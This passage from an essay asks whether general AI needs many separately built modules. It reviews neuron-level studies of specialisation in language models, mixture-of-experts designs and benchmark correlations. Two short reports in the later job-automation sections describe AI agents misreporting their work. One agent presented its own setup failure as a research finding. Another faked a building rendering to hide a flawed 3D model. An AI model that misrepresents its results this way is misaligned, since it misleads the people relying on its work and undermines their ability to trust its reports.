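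The first reply weakens the comparison but doesn't remove it. Seventeen years is about 149,000 hours, including sleep, which is still thousands of times less than a billion. Some of the gap may come from what evolution supplied before birth. LeCun's point about robots is also fair, and it limits what we can conclude from success in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* similarly suggests that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. But none of this is evidence for LeCun's own design until a machine built that way learns to drive, or to clear a table, from much less data.

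Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a theoretical reason to expect that general intelligence might need a designed set of parts. People learn from far less data and energy than today's AI, and Salatiello attributes this partly to the brain's modularity. He also appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if a coin has come up heads nine times and every possible sequence of ten tosses is equally likely, no rule for guessing the tenth toss does better than chance. A learner therefore has to make assumptions that suit its problems. But the theorem doesn't require a separate set of assumptions for each subject. The real world is only one of the possible worlds, and a few assumptions, such as that nearby things tend to affect one another,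 may suit most of it.

### Liu's argument from architecture

Liu's argument would count against LeCun's design as well as against language models. It appeared in the journal Discover Artificial Intelligence in October 2025. A summary under the same title, OwnYourAI's *Artificial neural network and the prospect of AGI*, divides it into nine steps, which come down to four:

1. The human mind is not a Fodorian module, and does not consist only of Fodorian modules.
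2. Today's neural networks are Fodorian modules.
3. A machine made of one such network, or of many, therefore has a radically different architecture from the human mind.
4. We should therefore not expect such a machine to reach human-level AI.

Most people in the modularity debate could accept the first premise. Massive modularity allows the mind's modules to share information and even parts, and people who reject it can appeal to Fodor's argument that general reasoning draws on anything a person knows.

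The second premise is much more doubtful. OwnYourAI gives two reasons for it. The first is that a trained network is encapsulated, because it calculates its output only from its input and its weights. The second is that the network is domain-specific, because it specialises in the function it learned to calculate. The summary applies these reasons to transformers, to JEPA and to mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of input to a few of many subnetworks.

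By that standard, the human brain is encapsulated too, because it can consult only its senses and what it has stored. Fodor meant that a module can't use what the rest of the same mind knows, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion. A language model doesn't usually have this limit. If it has a search engine, it can also look up the opening hours of Max's bank before it judges the confederate's story.

Liu's defenders could reply that the network itself doesn't do the searching. It produces a request, an ordinary program carries it out, and the results come back as new input, while the network's weights stay fixed. This is accurate, but it means the argument applies only to networks without tools, and few developers now propose to reach general AI with those. Even without tools, a model can use any fact it has learned or read in the conversation, whatever the subject.

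Domain specificity fails for a similar reason. A network trained only to translate has a fairly narrow subject matter, but a language model works with contracts, proofs, recipes and computer code. Even if its single domain is predicting text, that domain includes everything people write about, so it isn't narrow in Fodor's sense. Some of Fodor's other marks do fit. For example, a model processes whatever prompt it receives and can't report most of its intermediate steps. But its outputs are hardly "shallow" when they include proofs of a kind that used to take people months.

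A system made of encapsulated parts also need not be encapsulated itself. A neuron responds only to the signals that reach it and to its own internal state, so it is more encapsulated than any language model. A brain can still combine information from many sources because its neurons pass signals to one another. A group of networks could do the same. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) notes that some AI researchers use "module" for a repeated building block, which need not specialize in any subject.

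Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would also require that a machine with a radically different architecture can't match the human mind. A pocket calculator multiplies very differently from a person and does it better. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) takes a more careful position than Liu's. It accepts that silicon can think, but only if it has the right organisation, and argues that some functions need specialised structure before training begins. To use this against language models, a critic would have to show that a particular function needs such structure and that training can't produce that structure.

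Whether general intelligence needs a designed set of parts is mostly a matter for experiment. *How Philosophers and Scientists View Cognitive AI* argues that facts about a model's architecture, size and training are often not enough to settle what it can do. We can now watch neural networks reason about unfamiliar problems, which is much better evidence than how their design resembles or differs from that of brains. Liu's caution would be reasonable if those differences were all we knew about them. Their reasoning doesn't settle whether they can learn everything else people do, such as driving in any conditions or running a household. If they can't, we can't tell from Liu's argument what to add, so we can't use it to estimate how long adding it would take.

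## Specialised parts inside trained neural networks

Pinker, Marcus and LeCun all want designers to build some of the parts of an artificial mind, but training might produce them instead. Developers normally start a network with random weights, so if some of its neurons (the units that do the calculating) later matter mostly for grammar and others mostly for arithmetic, that division must have formed during training.

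### Forty-six tasks in six language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for divisions of this kind in six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks from four domains, which they had matched to separate networks in the human brain. The language tasks included choosing the verb form that agreed with a subject. Formal reasoning covered arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. Physical reasoning included predicting whether a rubber duck would float, and social reasoning included saying how someone feels after winning a competition.

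Each task consists of pairs of very similar questions with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" (101) and "86 + 16 =" (102). A neuron that helps to work out the answer should respond differently to the two questions, while one that responds to all sums alike will not.

A direct way to test a neuron is to run the model on 86 + 15, give that one neuron the output it had for 86 + 16, and see how far the model moves from 101 towards 102. Each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million of the neurons in question, so testing them one by one would take far too long. Han and colleagues used a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every such swap at once:

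attribution = (z₁ − z₂) × g

Here z₁ is the neuron's output for 86 + 15, and z₂ is its output for 86 + 16. The last term, g, is the rate at which the model's preference for 101 over 102 changes as the neuron's output changes. Suppose a neuron's output is 2.0 for 86 + 15 and 0.5 for 86 + 16, and g is 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6, so the swap would weaken the model's preference for 101 by about 0.6. If g were zero, the score would be zero however much the neuron's output changed, because the change would not affect the choice of answer. The scores are approximate because the method assumes that effects grow in proportion to the size of the change.

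For each task, the researchers added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs, usually about 1,000, and listed the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest totals. For every two tasks, they then divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

To check that the listed neurons mattered, they took the list for one task and replaced those neurons' outputs while the model did another. They gave each neuron the output it would have had for the other question in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, but by only 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

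| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

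The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in lost accuracy was not statistically significant. The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, whose many tasks make up about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. If all four domains count equally, the average loss within a domain is 19.1 points.

Han and colleagues also asked one of the models how heat ages a rubber band. When they disabled its language neurons, it got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes, rather like the men with brain injuries who had lost most of their grammar but could still calculate. When they disabled the neurons for physical reasoning, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

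### The comparison with GPT-2

The groups might come from the wording of the tasks, since questions about feelings share many words, as do questions about objects. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights that is good at grammar but can't do most of the reasoning tasks. A model has to answer both questions in a pair correctly to score, so guessing would give 25 per cent. GPT-2 scored 77 per cent on language but 3 per cent on formal, 5 per cent on physical and 9 per cent on social reasoning. It did worse than chance on the reasoning tasks because it tended to prefer the same answer to both questions.

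GPT-2's key neurons for language were largely separate from the rest, but those for the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly separated from one another. GPT-2 was given the same questions as the larger models, so shared words alone probably don't explain the groups. The researchers also grouped the tasks by wording. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the four domains and 1 is perfect agreement, the best of four wording measures scored 0.39, while neuron overlap scored 0.78.

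The comparison is weaker evidence that a model must become modular to reason. GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size, data and later training. And if a model responds almost identically to two questions, attribution patching has little to measure. A better test would be to follow one large model through training and check whether the groups form at the same time as the abilities.

### How separate the parts are

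An overlap of 12.9 per cent is modest. If two tasks each have 2,000 key neurons, they share about 460 of them, or 23 per cent. Most of the key neurons for one task are therefore not key for a typical other task in the same domain. Two tasks from different domains share only about 120, but that is still far more than the two or so they would share if each set were drawn at random from two million neurons.

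The separation also fades when the lists cover the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 per cent. The overlap is then 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. Some of this is a mathematical effect of comparing longer lists, but the result also suggests that strong specialisation is limited to a small set of neurons, while many others contribute a little to all sorts of tasks. In one model, interfering with the top 5 per cent lowered scores by 16.6 points even in other domains.

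The accuracy losses were large partly because of how the researchers interfered with the neurons. Giving a neuron its output for a different question pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When they instead set each neuron in the same model to its average output, which only removes information, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses were still larger within domains than across them, but the model evidently performed quite well without these neurons.

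Han and colleagues also chose the four domains in advance, based on brain research, although nobody has scanned people doing many of these tasks. A program that grouped the tasks by shared neurons produced nearly the same domains, but the researchers had set it to make four groups. A different set of tasks or number of groups might divide the same neurons differently.

Specialised neurons also need not be encapsulated. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that each component of a transformer receives the sum of the outputs of the components before it. The neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same middle and late layers, so a neuron that matters mainly for physical reasoning may still receive information about people's motives. These groups of neurons are modules in the sense that each does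 a limited job, but they are not Fodorian modules.

Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation stops different kinds of thinking from interfering with one another. A model predicting the end of a detective novel, for instance, may need to work out both the path of a bullet and the motives of a suspect. If the same neurons did both jobs, training that improved one could damage the other. In brains, specialisation may also save energy by keeping most neurons quiet. But training doesn't penalise a language model for using more neurons, so saving energy can't be the only reason for specialisation. Han and colleagues also suggest that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems, but earlier experiments make this less certain.

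### Networks that specialised and networks that didn't

In 2019 a group of neuroscientists trained small networks on 20 tasks of the kind that researchers give to monkeys, such as remembering a direction or comparing two signals. In a typical network of 256 units, the units formed about a dozen clusters, each serving a process that several tasks had in common. One cluster served tasks in which the right response is to move away from a signal, and disabling it made the network worse at those tasks.

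The group then trained 256 networks with different settings. The activation function, the rule that converts a unit's total input into its output, affected clustering most. Among networks that learned all 20 tasks, more than 80 per cent formed more than five clusters when the output could keep rising with the input. When the output levelled off, about 80 per cent formed only two, the fewest the method could report. At this scale, then, a network could learn all the tasks without much specialisation. Large language models mostly use functions that don't level off, which may explain some of their specialisation.

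Networks with specialised parts do not always reuse them. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* found that networks trained on similar tasks learned building blocks for jobs such as memory and categorisation, and often used the same block in several tasks. But Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, found that common networks often fail to reuse their parts. Their method learns which weights a network needs for a given function and switches off the rest. A network that has to learn the same operation again in each new setting will need more data, and may fail on unfamiliar combinations, as Marcus complains.

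Networks trained on images offer a closer comparison with the brain. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained some networks to recognise faces, some to recognise objects, and some to do both. Networks trained on only one task were poor at the other, while those trained on both developed separate systems for faces and objects. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages remained general and only the final ones were specific to faces. One of the researchers, the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, said they "didn't build anything face-ish" into the network. A face area in an adult brain could form in the same way, though the experiment doesn't show that it does.

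### Looking for the brain's networks in language models

Neuroscientists find the human language network by comparing brain activity when people read sentences with activity when they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, did the same with language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They selected the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to sentences and set their outputs to zero. The models, which had all continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", now produced gibberish. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen units usually made no difference.

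They found language units in every model they tested, but only three of ten models had units that mattered especially for harder mathematics problems, and only four had such units for questions about false beliefs. None of these models had more than 13 billion weights, so larger ones might be more specialised. But *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) applied the method to models with up to 90 billion weights, and its results cast doubt on whether the method finds the right units for mathematics and theory of mind.

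Hanna and colleagues doubt the result for language too. A few units in a language model have outputs up to 20 times as large as those of their neighbours, and a method that looks for big differences in activity is likely to select them. Setting such a unit to zero can severely impair everything the model does. This could explain why AlKhamissi and colleagues' models could no longer do any task presented in words, whereas Han and colleagues' interference with language neurons lowered scores in other domains by only half a point. Han and colleagues disabled a smaller share of neurons and used realistic outputs instead of zeros, partly to avoid this problem.

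Hanna and colleagues used their own, stricter method to find a task's "circuit", the smallest set of connections that can do the task nearly as well as the whole model. They tested a circuit by leaving it unchanged and feeding the rest of the model signals from an altered prompt. For example, the model might have to supply the verb after "The keys on the cabinet" while everything outside the circuit gets signals from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still answers "are", the circuit contains what the model needs to choose the verb. They accepted a circuit once it recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance.

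They did this for ten tasks in five models with two to eight billion weights. Five tasks were about grammar and word meanings, and five required a model to reason, follow a situation or recall a fact. The median overlap among the circuits for the first five tasks was only 15 per cent, whereas they would overlap heavily if the models had a single language network like the brain's. The median overlap between those circuits and the circuits for the other five tasks was 11 per cent.

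Running one task's circuit on another task showed a clearer division. A circuit for one language task recovered a median of 11 per cent of the model's performance on another language task, while circuits run on a task of the other kind recovered between 1 and 5 per cent. This is some evidence of separation, but even circuits for the same kind of task were poor substitutes for one another.

These results are closer to those of Han and colleagues than they first appear. The circuits contained between about 0.7 and 3 per cent of a model's connections, so they included many weaker contributors that Han and colleagues' shortest lists left out. When Han and colleagues used longer lists, the domains also became much less distinct. Both studies are consistent with a few highly specialised neurons working alongside a large shared system.

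### Mixture of experts

Engineers also build divisions into many language models, mainly to save computing. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small learned component called the router selects a few of a layer's subnetworks, or experts, for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts

where x is the layer's input for that token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it.

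Suppose a layer has four experts, and the router scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the current token. If the layer uses two experts per token, it runs those with scores of 2 and 1, and the other two do no calculation for that token. A common formula gives the higher-scoring expert a weight of e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73, and the other 0.27. If their outputs are 4 and 1, the layer's output is 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 1, or 3.19. In a real model, each expert's output is a list of thousands of numbers, and the layer combines the corresponding numbers in the same way.

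Using only some of a network's weights for each token can greatly reduce computation. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion, or 5.5 per cent, for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion for each token.

Engineers decide how many experts a model has and how many run at a time, but they don't usually assign them subjects. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so a division of labour has to emerge here too. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that many experts do narrow jobs that depend on their position in the model. In its examples, experts in early layers join pieces of words, those in the middle handle grammar, deeper ones retrieve knowledge about a subject, and those near the end keep the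 formatting correct. Only some of these resemble what the word "expert" suggests, such as a specialist in chemistry or law.

Studies disagree about how much the division matters. The survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) cites the open model OLMoE, whose experts are strongly specialised, and image models in which some experts mainly process particular kinds of picture. But *MoE Lens* (2026) found that some models depend mainly on a few experts, while the others add very little to the final prediction.

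The amount of specialisation also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) measured how much weight routers gave each expert for Hebrew and for English text. In a Qwen model, 56.2 per cent of experts received measurably more weight for one language than the other, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. Both are mixture-of-experts models, so that design alone doesn't determine how specialised the experts become.

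The boundaries that engineers set between experts also match the learned specialisation only roughly. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identified neurons that served only one subject within experts that handle several. It then measured whether each subject's neurons were concentrated in particular experts. For example, if law accounts for 10 per cent of all single-subject neurons but 30 per cent of those in one expert, that expert has three times its expected share of law neurons. Every subject's neurons were over-represented in some experts, but those experts could also contain neurons for other subjects.

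### When modular designs learn the wrong division

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie tested whether networks with built-in modules learn to use them properly. This is hard to judge with ordinary data because nobody knows the right division of labour. They therefore generated artificial data from a few simple rules, so that the ideal system would use one module for each rule.

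The right modules can help a good deal, and modular systems did best when researchers specified which module to use for each rule. When the systems had to learn the division themselves, they often divided the rules incorrectly. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022) calls the two problems collapse and poor specialisation. In a collapse, the system sends nearly everything to a few modules and hardly uses the others. With poor specialisation, it uses all the modules but mixes several rules within one, or divides one rule among several.

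Later work on translation gives another reason not to expect much from built-in boundaries. Some translation systems have separate parts for different languages and connect them with a shared "bridge", which is meant to help with language pairs the system was not trained on. *I Have an Attention Bridge to Sell You* (2024) compared such systems under equal computing budgets and found that the bridge never clearly helped. In most cases, an ordinary transformer matched or beat the best modular system. The experiments were small, however, and modular designs might do better with more languages or larger networks.

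A more recent attempt assigns experts to jobs modelled on the brain's networks. Han and colleagues report that this made a model easier to interpret and steer while preserving its ability to reason. Those are good reasons to build such a model, but preserved performance is not evidence that general AI can't be built until engineers find the right modules.

### Whether each part needs separate work

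Nobody designed the neurons that Han and colleagues found for problems about sums, floating ducks or hurt feelings. Developers chose the training data, and may have added more code or mathematics to improve those abilities, but they did not have to work out what a part for physical reasoning should contain or how to connect it to the part for language. This counts against premise 3 of the many-modules argument, which is that each part takes substantial separate work.

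Someone who accepts this could still defend the premise by saying that the separate work lies in the data. The object-recognition networks of Dobs and colleagues were poor at faces, so training does not supply every ability automatically. But much of the data needed for the four domains in the language models came together, because ordinary writing is about objects, people and numbers, and all of it has grammar. It contains much less about how hard to grip the lid of a jar, so a developer who wants a machine to open jars may have to collect that experience separately. The amount of separate work then depends on how many kinds of experience a general AI needs, and one kind can produce many parts.

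Network size also matters. The models that separated three kinds of reasoning had about 200 to 1,000 times as many weights as the GPT-2 model that did not. Training a larger network is expensive, but developers do not pay separately for each part.

These findings partly support premise 1, that general intelligence needs many specialised parts, because specialisation appears in both brains and capable language models. However, the small networks that learned 20 tasks with little clustering show that specialisation isn't always necessary.

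## Whether abilities rise together or one at a time

Training can produce specialised parts that nobody designed, but it might still have to produce them one at a time. Researchers can investigate this without examining a system's internals by tracking how abilities improve. Abilities should improve separately if general AI needs many independent parts, each for its own kind of task, and together if one learning process supplies all the parts.

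### What would count as rising together

One way to test whether abilities rise together is to compare many models and see whether those better at programming are also better at law. The usual measure is the correlation, r, which is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line and 0 when they are unrelated. Another way is to train a single model on programming and measure its law score before and after. If its programming score rises by ten points and its law score by eight, the training improved something that the two abilities share.

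Comparisons between models are easier to make, because companies publish so many scores, but they can make unrelated gains look connected. Suppose one team at a company collects programming exercises, another collects legal ones, and neither team's work improves the other's score. Over three successive models, the programming score goes from 20 to 40 to 60 and the law score from 30 to 50 to 70. The two scores are perfectly correlated, even though the gains came from separate work.

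Uneven scores can mislead too. A single learning process could produce a model that is good at programming and poor at law because its training data contained many programs and few contracts. The gap might also arise because the law test is harder.

### The general factor in human test scores

Psychologists have argued about a similar pattern in people for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He explained this with a single underlying factor, general intelligence, or g.

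Suppose many people take four tests, in vocabulary, arithmetic, shape puzzles and remembering digits, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.4. If we rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, the total variance is 4. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of this total as possible. Here it weights all four tests equally, and the result has a variance of 1 + 3 × 0.4, or 2.2. One number per person therefore captures 2.2/4, or 55 per cent, of the variance. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would capture only 25 per cent. Real sets of tests typically give a figure between 40 and 60 per cent.

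The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many independent elements of the mind can produce the same pattern of correlations between test scores as one general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 such elements, which vary in strength from person to person, and each test draws on 40 of them at random. A person's score is the sum of the elements the test uses. Any two tests share 16 elements on average (40 × 40/100), which gives an average correlation of 16/40, or 0.4.

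Thomson's model closely resembles the toolbox that Hanson's defenders describe, in which every task uses many modules. Under that theory, abilities should rise together, because improving any one element would help with 40 per cent of all tests. A strong general factor therefore counts against a mind with a separate module for each task, but not against one that uses many modules for each task.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called mutualism, in which abilities help one another to grow. A child who reads well learns more words, for instance, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. In a simple version with two abilities, their final levels are

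x₁ = K₁ + mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + mx₁

where K₁ and K₂ are the levels each would reach without the other, and m is the amount of help. If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the correlation between the final levels is 2m/(1 + m²). With m at 0.2, that is about 0.38. The two abilities started out independent and became correlated as they developed.

Factor analysis also describes only how people differ. Nobody can do arithmetic without a working heart, but no heart factor appears in test scores, because nearly everyone tested has a heart that works well enough. Similarly, most language models share much the same design, so comparing them can't show how much that design contributes.

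### One dimension in language-model scores

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to language models' scores on standard benchmarks. Three components captured about 97 per cent of the variance. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, which they called general capability. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming.

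They also compared models within the same family, which usually have similar designs and data but different sizes. The components rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, so each tenfold increase in computing power added about the same amount. This is better evidence for a shared cause than the 97 per cent, because developers who enlarge a model don't normally work on each skill separately. But the benchmarks tested abilities that are fairly simple by today's standards.

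The number of factors also depends on which tests and models a researcher includes. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on 17 newer benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. We would expect a much bigger difference if each category depended on its own part. However, Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. The example of the invented company with separate teams for programming and law had the same problem.

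Epoch AI combines such benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In essence, the expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores rise. With a at 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88 per cent, and one two units below it should score 12 per cent.

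The method would give every model a single number even if its abilities were unrelated, so the index is evidence of a shared ability only if it predicts a model's separate scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that it predicts them very well across 39 benchmarks. In a principal component analysis of the same data, the largest component captured about half the variance, and its largest benchmark weights were fairly similar. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the scores look more uniform than they are.

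The next component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and office tasks but relatively weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness". The remaining components were no larger than expected from random data.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes unrelated work, but developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and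 its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. This could be the result of general improvement or of separate work on such problems, and benchmark scores can't distinguish between the two.

### Uneven abilities

The general component is of little use in predicting whether a model can do a particular job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks for its researchers without help. The estimates are 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories: 69 per cent for communication,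 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

These figures show how well agents did different jobs over roughly the same period, not how fast they improved at each. A single ability could produce them if monitoring a run is much easier than writing that code. In the formula above, with a = 1, a difference in difficulty of about 2.4 units is enough to produce the gap between 79 and 25 per cent.

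OpenAI does report change over time for tasks of different lengths. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success roughly tripled in both groups, as one would expect if a single ability had improved. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Both groups also contain many kinds of work, so success could have risen sharply on one kind and not at all on another.

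A single ability can't explain why one model beats another on one test and loses to it on a different one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a programming benchmark by 65.5 to 61.2 per cent, but lost to it on business workflows by 41.4 to 53.9. Unless this is due to chance or to differences in how the models were set up, the best models differ in more than one way. This is compatible with a large general component across all models, just as height matters a great deal in basketball but is a poor guide to which professional is best.

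Finding a common unit for progress in different abilities is harder still. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens Epoch AI's index to IQ because in both, the size of a unit depends on the statistical model's assumptions. Nobody can say that programming has improved twice as much as writing without first deciding what counts as an equal step in each.

### From benchmarks to jobs

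Epoch AI has also tried giving models its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models met 65 per cent of the requirements it would set for an employee. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on those that needed judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 designed a graphic cluttered with too much information, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style.

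Newer models still have the problem. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the capabilities index. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the staff standard on any task. A model can meet most of the requirements and still fail, because one serious mistake is enough for an employer to send the work back.

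In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI but describes similar weaknesses in very different subjects. He asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It gathered the material accurately, but first produced a joyless website full of tests. When asked for original research, it wrote a clever 182-page paper on company registration fees. The paper was that long because the model added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

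These failures don't divide neatly by subject. Poor judgment about what to leave out spoiled both a graphic and an economics paper, although the model was capable in both fields. A theory with one module for each subject would not predict this. The weakness seems more likely to be in something that many tasks share, so improving it could improve many kinds of work at once.

The Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance jobs, may show another weakness shared across fields. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the test has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The agents were worst at operating professional software. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an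 attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was still flawed. An agent that learned to use such software well might improve in architecture, animation and product design together.

The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the index's projects in October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. The rise from about six projects to about 99 is hard to explain if each kind of project needed its own invention, but an overall average doesn't show whether every field improved or a few account for most of the gain.

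### Training for one field at a time

Epoch AI reports that developers are investing heavily in specialised data, including simulated workplaces where a model can practise the tasks of one industry and receive rewards for doing them well. It considers this stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is. But a company might buy accounting exercises either because they improve accounting alone or because they also teach a model to check figures and follow long instructions in any field, and the spending would look the same.

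There is some evidence of transfer to new tasks. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling robots, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Hindustan Times gives its score as 64.9 per cent, against 27.6 for Fable 5.1. It also outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots. But the model may still have been trained on other robot tasks. To measure transfer properly, Anthropic would have to compare two models that were identical except that only one was trained on the robot data.

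Epoch AI suggests that outsiders could find an unusual skill that no developer has trained for and see whether models with high general scores are also better at it. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for a model.

Even if transfer is weak, abilities could keep rising together as long as companies can pay for the data and computing power. Each field would still need separate work, as in premise 3 of the many-modules argument, even if one training method served them all. Progress would then depend heavily on investment, so a fall in spending would slow it in every field that still needed work.

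### Whether general intelligence exists

LeCun thinks the concept of general intelligence is confused. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which he said that human intelligence "is actually quite specialized". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he went further on a podcast in December 2025 and said there was no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people only seem general to themselves. He cited chess as evidence of their limits, saying that computers easily beat people because human memory is too small to search through many possible moves.

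Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it meets. But he argued that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that the models behind today's AI are similar. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and the Boeing 747.

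LeCun and three colleagues answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for assigning yes or no to each combination, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise all 1,024 results. With 40 questions, there would be over a trillion results to memorise.

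Nobody is universal in this sense, but almost none of the rules that people can't learn would be useful to them. Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time and memory is weak too, since even an old home computer could compute anything computable if it had unlimited memory. His point about chess and aircraft is stronger because it concerns what people have actually learned to do outside the conditions in which they evolved. For a machine meant to do the full range of human intellectual work, it makes little difference whether that range counts as "general".

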